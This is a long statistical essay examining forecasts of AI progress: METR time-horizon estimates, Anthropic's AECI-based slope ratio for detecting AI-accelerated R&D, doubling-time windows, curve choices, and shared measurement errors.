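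The exact number of points per doubling matters less. Epoch AI says that when the public index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits a formula that comes to about 4.5 points per doubling when converted to the public index's scale. Under Epoch's rule of thumb, a gap of 7 or 8 points would be 1.4 to 1.6 doublings, which would turn 12 hours into 32 to 36. This applies a rule for the public index to Anthropic's index, so the agreement is only approximate.

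Donahue's fit to 14 models released from o1 onwards had an R² of 0.977 and gave a much lower answer, about 16 hours at 50% and 2.7 hours at 80%. His capability scores came from developers' reported results on public benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on several of these, including 94.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Donahue warns that saturated benchmarks may hide part of its lead. His fit also predicted about 9 hours for Opus 4.6, which METR had measured at 12, so the forecast for its successor started from a lower base.

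The choice of index seems to matter for the same reason. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that outside estimates placed Mythos Preview on the public index's existing trend, while Anthropic's version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and *agentic* tasks, in which a model carries out many steps by itself, while advanced mathematics influences the public index more.

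| Basis of the estimate for Mythos Preview | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| AECI fit, original | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |
| AECI fit, revised after the measurement | 33.8 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Speed of Anthropic's index | 87 hours | none |
| 7 or 8 points at 5 points per doubling | 32 to 36 hours | none |
| Public benchmarks, models from o1 onwards | 16.4 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Release dates of eight Claude models | 13.7 hours | 2.2 hours |
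| Measured, early version | at least 16 hours | 3.1 hours |

Donahue's 80% forecast was the closest, 0.2 of a doubling too low, although his R² was lower than the consultant's. He also fitted six kinds of curve to a larger set of 19 models. The cubic had the highest R², at 0.978, and predicted a 50% horizon of 7.7 hours for Mythos Preview, well below what METR had already measured for the less capable Opus 4.6. A straight line, with an R² of 0.946, predicted 15.9 hours. The cubic followed the old points more closely because it could bend more, and it continued to bend beyond them.

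### Two ability scores from similar tests

A capability score and a time horizon sound like different kinds of quantity, one an abstract index and the other a length of time. Statistically they are close relatives. Both come from *item response theory*, the branch of statistics that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of exam questions from who answered what correctly. For the public index, Ho and colleagues model the score of a model m on a benchmark b as

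score = σ[s_b(C_m − D_b)]

where σ is the logistic function, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and s_b says how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. METR's curve gives the chance that model m completes a task that takes a human time t:

chance of success = σ(a_m − k_m · log₂ t)

The chance of success is 50% when log₂ t equals a_m/k_m, so the log of the time horizon serves as the model's ability and the log of the human time as the task's difficulty. A line relating log time horizon to the AECI therefore relates two test-based ability scores.

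Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that human task times contribute little to the shape of METR's time-horizon chart. They let the data determine how difficult a task of each length was for AI, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They then estimated each model's ability, stretched and shifted the estimates to METR's scale, and compared them with METR's log time horizons, which gave an R² of 0.996. These ability estimates matched METR's figures better than their own re-estimated time horizons did. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's method may inadvertently be measuring ability on the test suite.

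We should expect some agreement between two such scores whatever they test. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and it was only slightly higher for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks (0.79), than for pairs in different categories (0.68). (Epoch AI's description of its method reverses these last two figures.) The public index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, partly because it is calculated from them. Epoch AI singles out METR's time horizons as an example of correlations inflated by a wide range of release dates, since they cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5.

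Ho and colleagues tested their formula by fitting it to about 60% of the models with a METR time horizon and predicting the rest, which gave an R² of 0.85. The same test using only FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, gave an R² of 0.97, but it included only about ten models, and they caution that very high correlations are easy to get with so few. They chose the test models at random, so most of them lay between models used in the fit, whereas Mythos Preview lay beyond all of them.

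Both measures appear to show faster progress from 2024 onwards, but this could also be a distortion they share. METR's suite combines very short software tasks with longer ones. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady improvement will look faster once models reach them. Many of the benchmarks that entered the public index from 2024 onwards tested multistep reasoning, just as developers began training models to reason at length. If these benchmarks also separated models more sharply, they could have made the index rise faster from the same point. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, since real progress may have sped up too. But the two measures would agree in either case, so their agreement cannot rule out a shared distortion.

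The overlap is an advantage for a forecaster who only wants to predict METR's next figure. An index that includes many coding tasks ought to predict performance on METR's software tasks because the tasks are similar. The consultant used the AECI in roughly this way, making dated numerical predictions that METR's measurements could contradict. A good result would have supported using the index to anticipate those measurements, but it would have been much weaker evidence that either number tracks useful work outside the tests.

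Forecasts beyond METR's longest tasks also assume that the roughly straight relationship found so far continues. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why it should for tasks longer than 30 hours. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If difficulty levelled off again beyond 30 hours, a small gain in ability could add days to the time horizon; if it rose steeply, a large gain might add only a few hours. Testing the 40-hour forecast therefore requires longer tasks. METR began reporting on some in November 2026, in its next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains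 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks would take humans far longer than those in the original suite, and some are more open-ended, so a horizon measured on them may not continue the old scale.

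## Did progress speed up? Anthropic's slope ratio

The 87-hour forecast for Mythos Preview relied on a *slope ratio*, the rate of improvement after a chosen date divided by the rate before it. Anthropic introduced the measure in the Mythos Preview system card to find out whether AI was speeding up AI development at the company. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic reasons that AI cannot have accelerated progress if progress as a whole has not accelerated, and that the cause of any acceleration would still have to be determined.

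### From benchmark results to a ratio

The calculation starts with the AECI, for which Anthropic pools Epoch AI's public results with its own. The combined data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic fits the item response model to all the data at once, so that all the benchmarks share one scale of difficulty. A model can be scored without results on every benchmark, but the fewer results it has, the wider its error bars. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the public data to the internal data. If the scores of older Claude models come mainly from public benchmarks and those of newer ones from internal benchmarks, an error in that connection would change the slope of the whole trend.

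Anthropic then treats each setting of a model (how long the model reasons before answering, for example) as a separate entry and keeps only the model's highest-scoring entry. This slightly favours models with many settings. After that, Anthropic drops every model that did not set a new record.

The last step is to choose a breakpoint, fit one straight line to the models before it and another to the models after it, and divide the later slope by the earlier one. Anthropic did this with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The third breakpoint gave a ratio between these two.

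Anthropic concedes that its trend line "only observes a small number of datapoints", but argues that the old trend was steady enough for a real departure to show. That seems right. According to the system card for Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a line through the eight earlier record-setting models. For eight evenly spaced releases, the 95% prediction interval for the ninth is ±3.1 residual standard deviations. Mythos Preview's score falls outside that interval if the residual standard deviation of the earlier models was below about 1.9 points, which is likely given how straight the trend had been. Mythos Preview was therefore probably better than the old trend predicted, but it is much harder to tell from a single new model how fast Anthropic's models were now improving.

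### How one model produced a ratio of 4.28

With the break at Opus 4.6, the later slope depends on one new model, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced 61 days after Opus 4.6. The slope is 67.4 points a year, or about 11 points over those 61 days. If Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score another 61 days later, the slope would have been about 34 points a year and the ratio about 2.1. Launch dates also depend on decisions that have little to do with capability. Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

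The dependence on timing is easy to write down. Suppose the old line rises by b points a year, and a new model scores J points above it, Δ years after the break. If the new line starts from the old one at the break,

slope ratio = 1 + J / (b · Δ)

The Opus 4.7 card gives J as 5.8 and b as 13.6, and Δ is 0.167, so the ratio is about 3.6. If Opus 4.7 had come out only one month after Opus 4.6 with the same J, the ratio would have been 6.1. The ratio for any model above the old line grows without limit as the gap between releases shrinks.

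Dividing by a small Δ magnifies errors in the score as well. Anthropic later published an interval of 156.2 to 162.8 for Mythos Preview, around an estimate of 158.9. With everything else unchanged, the ratio falls from 3.6 to 2.4 at the low end of that interval and rises to 5.3 at the high end. A line through two points also fits them exactly, so its error can't be estimated from the fit.

The published intervals are probably too narrow. Anthropic obtains them by refitting the AECI 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two of these subsets share most of their benchmarks, so the scores vary less than they would if each refit used a fresh set. If we treat the benchmarks as a sample from a larger pool, this method makes the interval for a simple average half as wide as it should be. The AECI is more complicated than an average, but its intervals should also be too narrow.

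The ratio also depends on dropping models that set no record. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored 1.0 point above the old line. Including it in the later segment would lower the ratio from 3.6 to 2.3.

### Later models against the old line

Anthropic has kept reporting AECI scores, and the cards through September 2026 give the following values:

| System card | New model | AECI (95% interval) | Earlier models on the same fit | Position against the old line |
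|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Opus 4.7 | not stated | not stated | 1.0 above; Mythos Preview 5.8 above |
| May | Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | Opus 4.7: 154.1; Mythos Preview: 158.3 | on it |
| June | Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | Mythos Preview: 158.9 | above, about as far as Mythos Preview |
| July | Opus 5 | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | Mythos 5: 161.3 | above |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0) | Mythos 5: 159.5; Opus 5: 160.7 | above, by a similar margin |

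These rows do not all use the same scale. As abstatisticalconsulting noticed, the Mythos Preview card gave the reference score of 130 to the newer of the two Claude 3.5 Sonnet models, whereas Epoch gives it to the original. Anthropic corrected this in the Opus 4.7 card, where the slope of the old trend fell from 15.7 to 13.6 points a year. If the AECI also fixes GPT-5 at 150, as the public index does, the correction spread the same 20 points over a wider range of ability and so lowered every slope. The correction would explain the whole drop if the newer Sonnet scored about 2.7 points above the original. A change of scale multiplies both slopes by the same number, so it does not change their ratio, but slopes from the two cards are not comparable.

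Each card also refits the index on an updated set of benchmarks. Between June and September, Mythos 5's score fell by 1.8 points as the number of benchmarks behind it rose from 67 to 97. Opus 5's score fell by 1.4 points after July, as its benchmarks increased from 40 to 64. Anthropic notes that such shifts are well within its error bars, but both are larger than the 1.25 points by which Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but if new models usually lose a point or two as more results come in, the newest point on the chart will usually be too high, and so will the later slope.

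Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 stayed on the old line. Anthropic left the ratios unchanged after Opus 4.8 because only record-setting models enter the calculation. Opus 4.7 is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview was accelerating research, because it came out so soon afterward. Mythos 5 was a better test. It scored 2.4 points more than Mythos Preview after about two months, or roughly 14 points a year, almost exactly the old rate. Anthropic argued that if gains had fed into the next model, Mythos 5 would have been further above the line. It concluded that the old trend had continued from a higher level, and in September it called the jump a "one-time event".

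One explanation for a single jump is that Mythos belongs to a new and larger class of models. Opus models should then have stayed on the old line, but Opus 5 scored 6.6 points more than Opus 4.8 had about two months earlier, although on a different set of benchmarks. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, calls it the first Opus on the "Mythos trend line". Whatever caused the jump had reached the Opus class within four months.

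In July, Anthropic left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation, saying its score was statistically indistinguishable from that of Mythos 5, although at 162.1 it was nominally the company's highest so far. In September, the company described Opus 5 as its previous frontier. Caution about a lead of less than one point is reasonable, but with so few models in the calculation, including or excluding one can change the ratio. The rule for including models should therefore be settled before their scores are known.

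A ratio above 1 also doesn't show that progress became faster and stayed faster. Suppose the index jumped by 5.8 points with Mythos Preview and then went on rising at the old rate. If we keep the old line fixed and join the new one to it at Opus 4.6, the ratio is 3.6 with Mythos Preview alone, 2.5 after adding Mythos 5, and still 2.0 after adding Mythos 5.1. Two joined straight lines cannot include a jump, so the fit makes the new line steeper instead. Someone who looked only at the ratio in September could have concluded that progress had doubled in speed, even though the index in this example rose at the same rate before and after the jump.

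### What Anthropic's checks can catch

Before publishing the ratio, Anthropic removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models to confirm that the result was relatively stable. This check can reveal a bend caused by one type of test, such as a set of coding tasks on which Mythos Preview happened to do well, but not a bias shared by most of the benchmarks. Most of them are internal and were included because Anthropic's staff regularly track them. If the company's training improves the abilities they measure more than others, that bias remains after any one family is removed. Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, and says that most of them are easier than Mythos Preview's level, so few can measure its score precisely. Removing models doesn't help check the break at Opus 4.6 either, because the slope after it depends on one new model.

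Anthropic also carried out a *walk-forward analysis*. For each past release date, it refitted the index using only the data available at the time. This matters because older models have had years of further testing, while the newest has only its launch results. If every model had looked like a break in the trend at launch and later returned to the line, Mythos Preview's departure from it would mean little. The downward revisions of Mythos 5 and Opus 5 are a reason to worry about this pattern, and walk-forward refitting can reveal it.

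Anthropic describes the purpose of this analysis but gives no numerical result. Even a favourable result would rest on only six comparisons, because the trend line needs at least three models before the next can be compared with it. The eight earlier models allow five comparisons, and Mythos Preview adds a sixth. If all six departures from the line came from the same distribution, the latest would be the largest one time in six, so its size would matter more than its rank. As Anthropic said in April, no analysis of past releases could show whether the models after Mythos Preview would keep improving faster.

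### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

Anthropic concluded that AI assistance had not caused a doubling of progress, and gave four reasons. The most direct is that it interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they confirmed that the AI models of the time had given no significant help. Anthropic admits that outsiders cannot check this because the details are sensitive, although it told external reviewers more. The interviews also miss any gains that Anthropic could not identify. And researchers can usually say who had an idea more easily than they can estimate how much longer it would have taken to test without a model writing some of the code.

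Anthropic also argues that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects work done with earlier models, so it doesn't measure what Mythos Preview will contribute. This is correct, but it only affects which model would be responsible for an acceleration. It gives no reason to think the earlier models contributed little.

Another argument is that making researchers more productive speeds up research by much less, because testing ideas at scale also takes computing power. Anthropic's staff reported a productivity gain of about 4 times, and the company estimates that this raised the overall pace by less than 2. It says that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. We can work out what this implies if the pace of progress varies as a power of productivity:

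pace multiplier = (productivity gain)^α

If a 40-fold productivity gain doubles the pace, α is ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19, and a fourfold gain multiplies the pace by only 1.3. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a fourfold gain would multiply the pace by about 1.75. That implies an α of 0.40, in which case a 5.6-fold gain would double the pace. The strength of Anthropic's argument therefore depends heavily on α, which the company does not state. METR suspects that the gains staff reported were too high, which would support Anthropic's conclusion whatever the value of α.

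The last argument concerns early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic investigated these claims and found that the contributions were real but smaller or different from what people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges a selection bias. It investigated claims that were already large, which had more room to shrink than to grow, and did not investigate contributions that nobody had noticed.

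These arguments make it plausible that AI was not the main cause of the jump in April, but they depend mostly on the judgement of people inside the company. Steady progress also doesn't necessarily rule out a large contribution from AI. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic called internal use of recent models a key factor in maintaining its current rate of progress. If that is right, progress would have slowed without those models, and the slope ratio could have stayed at 1 even while AI contributed a lot.

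### The case for a faster rate

The opposing view is that Mythos Preview began a lasting acceleration. The forecaster behind the 87-hour estimate explored what would follow if progress ran at about three times the old rate, near the middle of Anthropic's range, but thought it more likely that the model was an outlier. The released models are evidence against a rate that high. At three times the old rate of 13.6 points a year, the gain between 7 April and 1 September would have been about 16 points, compared with 5.5 at the old rate. The actual gain was about 5 points, which is the sum of the change from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in the June fit and the change from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 in the September fit.

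A doubled rate is harder to exclude. It would have added about 11 points, and the published intervals for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 imply an uncertainty of about ±6 points in the gain, if their errors are independent. So the evidence for a "one-time event" was not very strong either. There were also some signs of acceleration. METR found that Mythos 5.1's result on a test of training a small language model as quickly as possible was consistent with an above-trend gain in skills relevant to AI research, but added that Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks. In August, Anthropic had reported early signs of potential acceleration and warned that its internal indicators would be slow to reflect a recent change.

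The strongest evidence came from METR's investigation of Anthropic's research, published on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR had access to the scores of several unreleased Anthropic models, including three that finished training between July and October.

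In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and a card for a Haiku model at about 1.7. He considers a single step at Mythos Preview a valid reading of the released models, but says that the internal models rule it out. A rough calculation supports him on the released models. If the break is at 1 October 2025, a jump of 5.8 points followed by progress at the old rate gives a ratio of about 1.5. That is below METR's estimate of 1.9 but at the lower end of METR's interval, so the case against a single jump depends on the unreleased models.

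The choice of dates matters again here, because an unreleased model has no release date. If an analyst dates unreleased models by the end of their training and older models by their launch, the new points will be several weeks too early by comparison, which makes the later slope too steep. Including unreleased models from only the most recent period could also bias the result towards acceleration. METR did include at least one older unreleased model, from 2022.

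METR also disagreed with Anthropic's earlier account of the cause, at least for the later period. It attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI, whose contribution had grown over time, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. This does not necessarily contradict the April interviews, which concerned the work that led to Mythos Preview. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

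Outsiders still cannot check the explanation. McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's extensive redactions made METR's work harder to verify, and defended them partly on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. METR adds, in a text that uncutnews.ch published in German translation as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's independent reading of that evidence is considerably better than Anthropic's word alone, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important question.

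METR's review ended on 29 October, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026). Mythos 5.2 should score about 2.6 points above Mythos 5.1 at the old rate, or about 4.9 points above it at 1.9 times that rate. These predictions differ by 2.3 points, but the interval for Mythos 5.1 alone is nearly 11 points wide, so one more release is unlikely to settle whether progress sped up.

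## How fast are task lengths doubling? The choice of window and curve

METR's time horizons go back to GPT-2, from 2019, so a line fitted to them uses more models than Anthropic's slope ratio does. Forecasters usually summarise the line by its doubling time. Estimates based on nearly the same data range from about three months to more than six, mostly because analysts start the line at different dates.

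### From success rates to a doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, introduced the method, which has two stages. The first fits a separate success curve to each model and uses it to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, h. Each model attempts every task several times. Some tasks are variants of one another, so METR weights each task in a family of n by 1/√n to limit the influence of large families.

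The second stage plots log₂ h against release date and fits an ordinary least-squares line through the models that set a record when they came out. If the line rises by b doublings a day, the doubling time is 1/b days. The fit treats every horizon as exact, so Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes, gets the same weight as a model whose horizon METR has measured much more precisely.

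### What the starting date does to the forecast

In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its tasks and published doubling times for three windows. The last column below extends each trend from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

| Window starts | Record-setting models | Doubling time | 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | 196.5 days | July 2028 |
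| 2023 | 11 | 130.8 days (107 to 161) | September 2027 |
| 2024 | probably 9 | 88.6 days | February 2027 |

METR did not rerun any model from before 2023, so the longest series uses the horizons measured on the old tasks for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR does not say how many models are in the shortest window, but there would be nine if both 2023 versions of GPT-4 were among the 11.

Going from 320 minutes to 167 hours takes log₂(10,020/320), or 4.97, doublings. Counting from Opus 4.5's release in November 2025, that takes 440 days at the fastest rate and 976 at the slowest, a difference of almost 18 months. Across the published interval for the middle window's doubling time, the projected date varies only from May 2027 to February 2028, and the other two doubling times lie outside that interval. METR computes the interval by resampling tasks and attempts, so it accounts for chance in which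 tasks were in the suite, but not for the choice of window or chance in release dates.

Much of the difference between the two shorter windows comes from 2023. METR put the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and the November version at 3.6, so a line that starts in 2023 includes eight months with almost no progress. If we use only the endpoints, task length doubled every 151 days on average from the March version to Opus 4.5, and every 116 days from the November version. On the old tasks, the two versions were at 5.4 and 8.5 minutes, so the lack of progress over those eight months also depends on which tasks are used.

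Short windows also give noisier slopes. With evenly spaced releases, halving the number of models multiplies the slope's standard error by about 2.8, because there are fewer points and they cover less time. METR gives no interval for the window since 2024. If nine models spread evenly over 20 months scattered around the line by 0.4 doublings, the 95% interval for the doubling time would be roughly 78 to 103 days. Scatter of that size would not explain the gap between 89 and 131 days, so the growth rate probably did change.

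Other windows give different doubling times. METR's first report noted a possible speed-up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months, but this was based on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. *AGI Progress Journal* later calculated 45.5 days for the latest six months and 100 days since 2024. An analyst who picks the window after seeing the data can therefore report a doubling time anywhere from about 45 to 210 days.

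One way to choose between windows is to extrapolate from an earlier model and check whether the predicted date changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. Extrapolating from it to a 167-hour task gives December 2026 with the doubling time since 2024 and October 2027 with the doubling time since 2023, both within about two months of the dates in the table. The full-series rate gives February 2029, more than five months later than the date from Opus 4.5, because the horizons of recent models grew faster than that rate predicts.

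Later measurements are also evidence against using the longest window. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a forecaster at METR, says that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest results on 20 November 2026, and these show much longer horizons. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months (110 days).

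Extending the three January rates from Opus 4.5 to Astra's release in September 2026 gives predicted horizons of about 49, 24 and 14 hours, with the highest figure coming from the shortest window. A horizon of 40 hours would mean one doubling every 97 days since Opus 4.5. The comparison is loose, because METR added much longer tasks and "a working week" is not an exact horizon, but the seven-month rate looks clearly too slow. METR's original chart showed a doubling time of seven months. Faisal and Newsroom America both attribute a four-month doubling time to that chart, but the four-month figure comes from later windows.

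### Curves that agree about the past

A straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes that the doubling time stays constant. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. It used a Bayesian version of item response theory in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. The shapes were a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four predicted left-out data about equally well, but their forecasts were far apart:

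| Shape | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | March 2028 to May 2029 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | March 2027 to October 2028 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | May 2027 to January 2029 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The post associates the 125-year horizon with the AI Futures Project's threshold for automated coding. The straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. At that rate, Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would grow to 167 hours, about one working month, by September 2027. The post's one-month dates therefore seem to refer to a calendar month of about 730 hours, which the trend reaches nine months later.

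A good fit to recent data is weak evidence about 2030. Suppose progress follows a quadratic and an analyst fits a straight line to two years of closely spaced data. If the line and the quadratic typically differ by 0.1 doublings within the data, or about 7%, they will differ by 8.3 doublings four years after the data end, a factor of about 300. METR cannot measure any recent model's horizon to within 7%, so two years of data cannot rule out a bend of this size.

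A METR staff member replied that the data go back to 2019 and some of the shapes would probably fit the earlier models badly. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole range best. The arithmetic partly supports him. With seven years of data instead of two, the same 0.1-doubling bend grows to only 1.4 doublings four years later, though that is still a factor of 2.7 in task length.

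The longer record helps only if one smooth curve fits all of it. When the post refitted the curves to all of METR's models, the curves' scores were still close, and models from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a kink that none of the smooth curves followed well. The post expressed doubt that such old models were worth including in a forecast. If the pattern of progress changed in 2024, GPT-2 and GPT-3 are weak evidence of which way the newer trend bends.

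The choice then depends on reasons from outside the chart. One argument for acceleration is that an AI system that could do any human job would have no finite time horizon, so horizons must eventually grow faster than any exponential, but this gives no date for the acceleration. METR notes that the AI Futures Project's forecast of the first automated coder can move between 2028 and 2050 depending on how quickly successive doublings get easier, a parameter on which there is little data.

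### An S-curve and the models that came after it

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued instead that growth may be about to flatten. They fitted an S-curve to 15 record-setting models, the latest being GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. An S-curve starts out like an exponential, grows fastest at its inflection point and then approaches a ceiling. Ge and colleagues estimated that the inflection point had passed on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had found it to be far in the future.

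Ge and colleagues' curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they had chosen the curve to minimise squared error in minutes, while METR minimises it in the logarithm of minutes. In minutes, a 20% miss on a 160-minute horizon adds about 12 times as much squared error as mistaking a one-minute horizon for a ten-minute one, so the last few models largely determine the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every fit on the data used to make it, because there were too few models to hold any back. They wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

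Later models did not follow the S-curve, which had its inflection point around June 2025. This type of curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. In METR's January figures, the best horizons around that date were 121 minutes (o3, released in April) and 214 minutes (GPT-5, released in August), which would put the ceiling somewhere between 4 and 7 hours. Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of 12 hours, although its confidence interval extended below 7 hours. The interval for Mythos Preview was entirely above the implied ceiling, starting at 8.5 hours.

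Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which multiplies a base ability by a reasoning ability, each following its own S-curve. It put the inflection point for reasoning at June 2026 and stayed close to METR's projection until about July 2026, then levelled off. Extending GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at seven months per doubling gives only about 6 hours for July 2026, and Mythos Preview had already passed 6 hours that spring. Both the second model and the seven-month exponential were therefore too low even before the second model's plateau began.

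Task lengths may still level off at a higher ceiling, since the failure of a 7-hour ceiling is no evidence against a 700-hour one. METR has a good reason for not estimating a ceiling, because when the data cover only the rising part of an S-curve, small changes in the data produce very different estimates.

### Errors that every model shares

All these curves use the same tasks and estimates of how long humans take. If a mistake makes every task look twice as long, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. But a mistake that grows with task length changes the doubling time, and the points can still lie close to a line.

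The long tasks are the most likely source of such a mistake. In the January suite, humans had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks that METR rated at 8 hours or more, and METR's researchers estimated the time for the rest. METR later compared such estimates with real completion times for tasks that had both, and about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4 of the real time. Estimates for the tasks rated longest are probably too high on average, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to be rated among the longest.

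METR has argued that errors in its estimates of how long the longer tasks take hardly affect the doubling time, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. A twofold error at the long end would change the slope by about 8%. The argument is weaker for recent windows, which cover fewer doublings. The time horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is only 6 doublings. If the long tasks really take half as long as METR thinks, there were only 5 doublings, and the doubling time rises from 89 days to 106. If they take twice as long, it falls to 76 days.

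METR tried to remove the effect of noisy task times by adding extra noise, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes, while the estimates for models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed. METR considers the size of this correction very uncertain, but it would make the most recent part of the trend less steep.

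*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, even though a systematic error in human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not use the public data to test whether METR assigned its stronger people to the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks would look too short, which could change the doubling time.

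The success curve also introduces errors. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty on steep curves that made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, so the trend overstated growth. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%, or a third of a doubling. *AGI Progress Journal* gives METR's doubling time since 2023 as 122.6 days shortly before the correction, and Poleg gives about 129 days from a later file with 26 models. The later file also included new models, so the correction may explain only part of the change. Resampling the tasks could not have exposed the mistake, because every resample used the same faulty fit.

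The curve is also oddly sensitive to easy tasks. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have been 9 hours instead of 12. A few failures on easy tasks make the curve flatter, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR tried other curves, and for recent models the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%.

Estimates at 80% success vary much more. For one model, probably Opus 4.5, METR estimated 42 minutes, while the LessWrong reanalysis estimated about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length and about 5 minutes for a task picked at random. The 5-minute figure may be too low. A statistician who works with METR suggested that the reanalysis had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty, which makes long tasks look more unpredictable than they are.

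### Four measures of one speed-up

Agreement between measures would make a trend more credible if their errors were independent. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared the ECI, METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early data for each measure, predicted the later models' results, then added one observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months.

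This out-of-sample test is much more informative than R². On the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, a single straight line from 2023 onwards did worse than curves that speed up. A pair of lines did best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI does not commit to a growth rate. Epoch AI also knew about reasoning models when it chose which curves to test, and a forecaster in early 2024 would not have.

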